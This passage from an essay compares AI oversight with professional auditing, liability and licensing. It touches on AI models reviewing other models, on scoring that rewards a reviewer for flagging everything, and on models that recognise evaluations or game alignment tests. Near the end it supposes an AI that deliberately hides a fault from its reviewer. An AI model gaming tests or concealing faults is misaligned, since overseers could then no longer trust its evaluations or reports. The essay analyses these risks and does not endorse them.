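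Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. By contrast, a listed company can change its financial auditor but can't go without one.

Another obstacle is that auditors of AI don't yet have settled methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Under the negligence rule, a court would have to decide what a careful auditor should have done, with little except hindsight to guide it. An auditor who fears this may qualify every opinion so heavily that nobody learns anything from it.

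Large damages would not solve the problem either, because few auditors could pay them. If an auditor with $20 million in assets missed a fault that caused $10 billion of harm, it could pay only 0.2% of the loss.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models already review the work of other AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers classifiers that can block some actions and automated monitoring of how staff use the company's models. In one section, Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. Anthropic trained Claude, so Claude is a much less independent reviewer than METR, even if its comments are good.

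An AI model has no savings, licence or future clients to lose if it does a poor review. Some users nevertheless write threats or rewards into their prompts. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of tips of up to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now very old models. It also found that even adding a space to the end of a prompt could change an answer. If a single answer improves after a threat is added, the cause may therefore be the change in wording rather than the threat itself.

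Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that being polite to a model sometimes helped and sometimes harmed its performance, and that it was hard to predict which. In a later report in the same series, Meincke's group tested whether threatening a model or offering it a tip improved its answers to difficult exam questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy, though results on individual questions could change considerably. Answering exam questions isn't the same as reviewing plans, and newer models might respond differently, but these results give designers no reason to rely on threats in a prompt.

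Developers can score a model's reviews during training and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. This is more powerful than a threat in a prompt, which apparently doesn't change behaviour in the same way. But training can also reproduce defensive conservatism, as the earlier threshold example suggests.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad. A skilled reviewer catches 40 of the bad plans and wrongly flags 50 sound ones. A model that flags everything catches all 50 bad plans but raises 950 false alarms. The developer charges one point for each false alarm and either 10 or 100 points for each miss:

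| Penalty for a miss | Skilled reviewer | Model that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 points lost | 950 points lost |
| 100 points | 1,050 points lost | 950 points lost |

With the larger penalty, the useless reviewer scores better. This follows from arithmetic, not an experiment, and a developer would probably notice a model that flagged every plan. A smaller shift in the threshold would be easier to overlook, especially if the developer reported only the share of bad plans caught. To find out whether training has improved a reviewer's skill, developers need to measure misses and false alarms separately on plans it hasn't seen.

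Harsher penalties also can't remove a shared blind spot. Suppose an AI planner leaves a serious fault in 10 of every 100 plans. A reviewer that catches 80% of these faults misses two. But if the reviewer had similar training and can't recognise five of the ten, it catches four of the other five and misses six in total. Similarly, the two pressure regulators in the Merrimack Valley failed together because both relied on the same gas main.

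Repeat checks are much easier to arrange for a model than for a person. A developer can plant known errors in thousands of plans, mix them with sound ones, and give the same plan to several reviewers.

The tests need to look like real work, though, because an AI reviewer that behaves well only when it recognises a test would resemble an audit firm that keeps good files only for the inspector. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra also notes that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game alignment tests.

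### The best case for liability and licensing

The strongest argument for liability is that it can apply to the company that builds or uses the AI. That company can retrain the reviewer, pay for more human time or add an independent check, none of which an approving doctor can do alone. The evidence from auditing suggests that firms respond when their own exposure to liability rises.

Liability should work best where harm is fairly common, visible and easy to trace. Wrong prescriptions may meet these conditions. A patient who has a bad reaction knows which company prescribed the cream, and the company's records show what the AI recommended. But Kim and Li found that scans with little apparent benefit increased after lawsuits against Chinese hospitals. A liable AI company might also refer too many patients to a doctor just to be safe.

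American midwives are the most hopeful precedent for licensing, because their patients seem to have become safer when the midwives went from no training to basic training. Auditing AI companies is a young field, so a licence could keep out firms that don't understand how evaluations go wrong. But midwives could be taught practices already known to save lives, such as washing their hands. Until AI auditors know which of their methods work, an exam can test little more than general competence.

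A licensing law might help more by giving auditors rights than by threatening them. It could let a licensed auditor see the evidence and return the next year, even after a critical report. It could also have a public body choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. These are inferences, because nobody has tried such a system on AI companies.

### Where the comparison fails

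Courts are slow even for ordinary professions. If a claim took as long to arrive as the average malpractice claim in Florida, an AI system that made 100,000 decisions a day would make about 45 million more before the claim arrived, and its developer might already have replaced it. A lawsuit could still influence how the company built later systems, but it would come too late to correct the original.

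Some of the harms that worry AI researchers would also make a lawsuit impossible. The threat of a lawsuit deters people only if someone would survive the harm, prove who was at fault and collect the money. A penalty after an irreversible catastrophe would be worth very little, and developers would weigh the threat of one against the immediate profits from releasing a model.

The older professions also mostly look for honest mistakes. An AI system that deliberately hid a fault from its reviewer would be more like a client committing fraud, and auditors reported few of the major scandals that Ehrmann and Prinz studied. More fear of blame might have made some of those auditors look harder, but it would not have given them access to what their clients were hiding.
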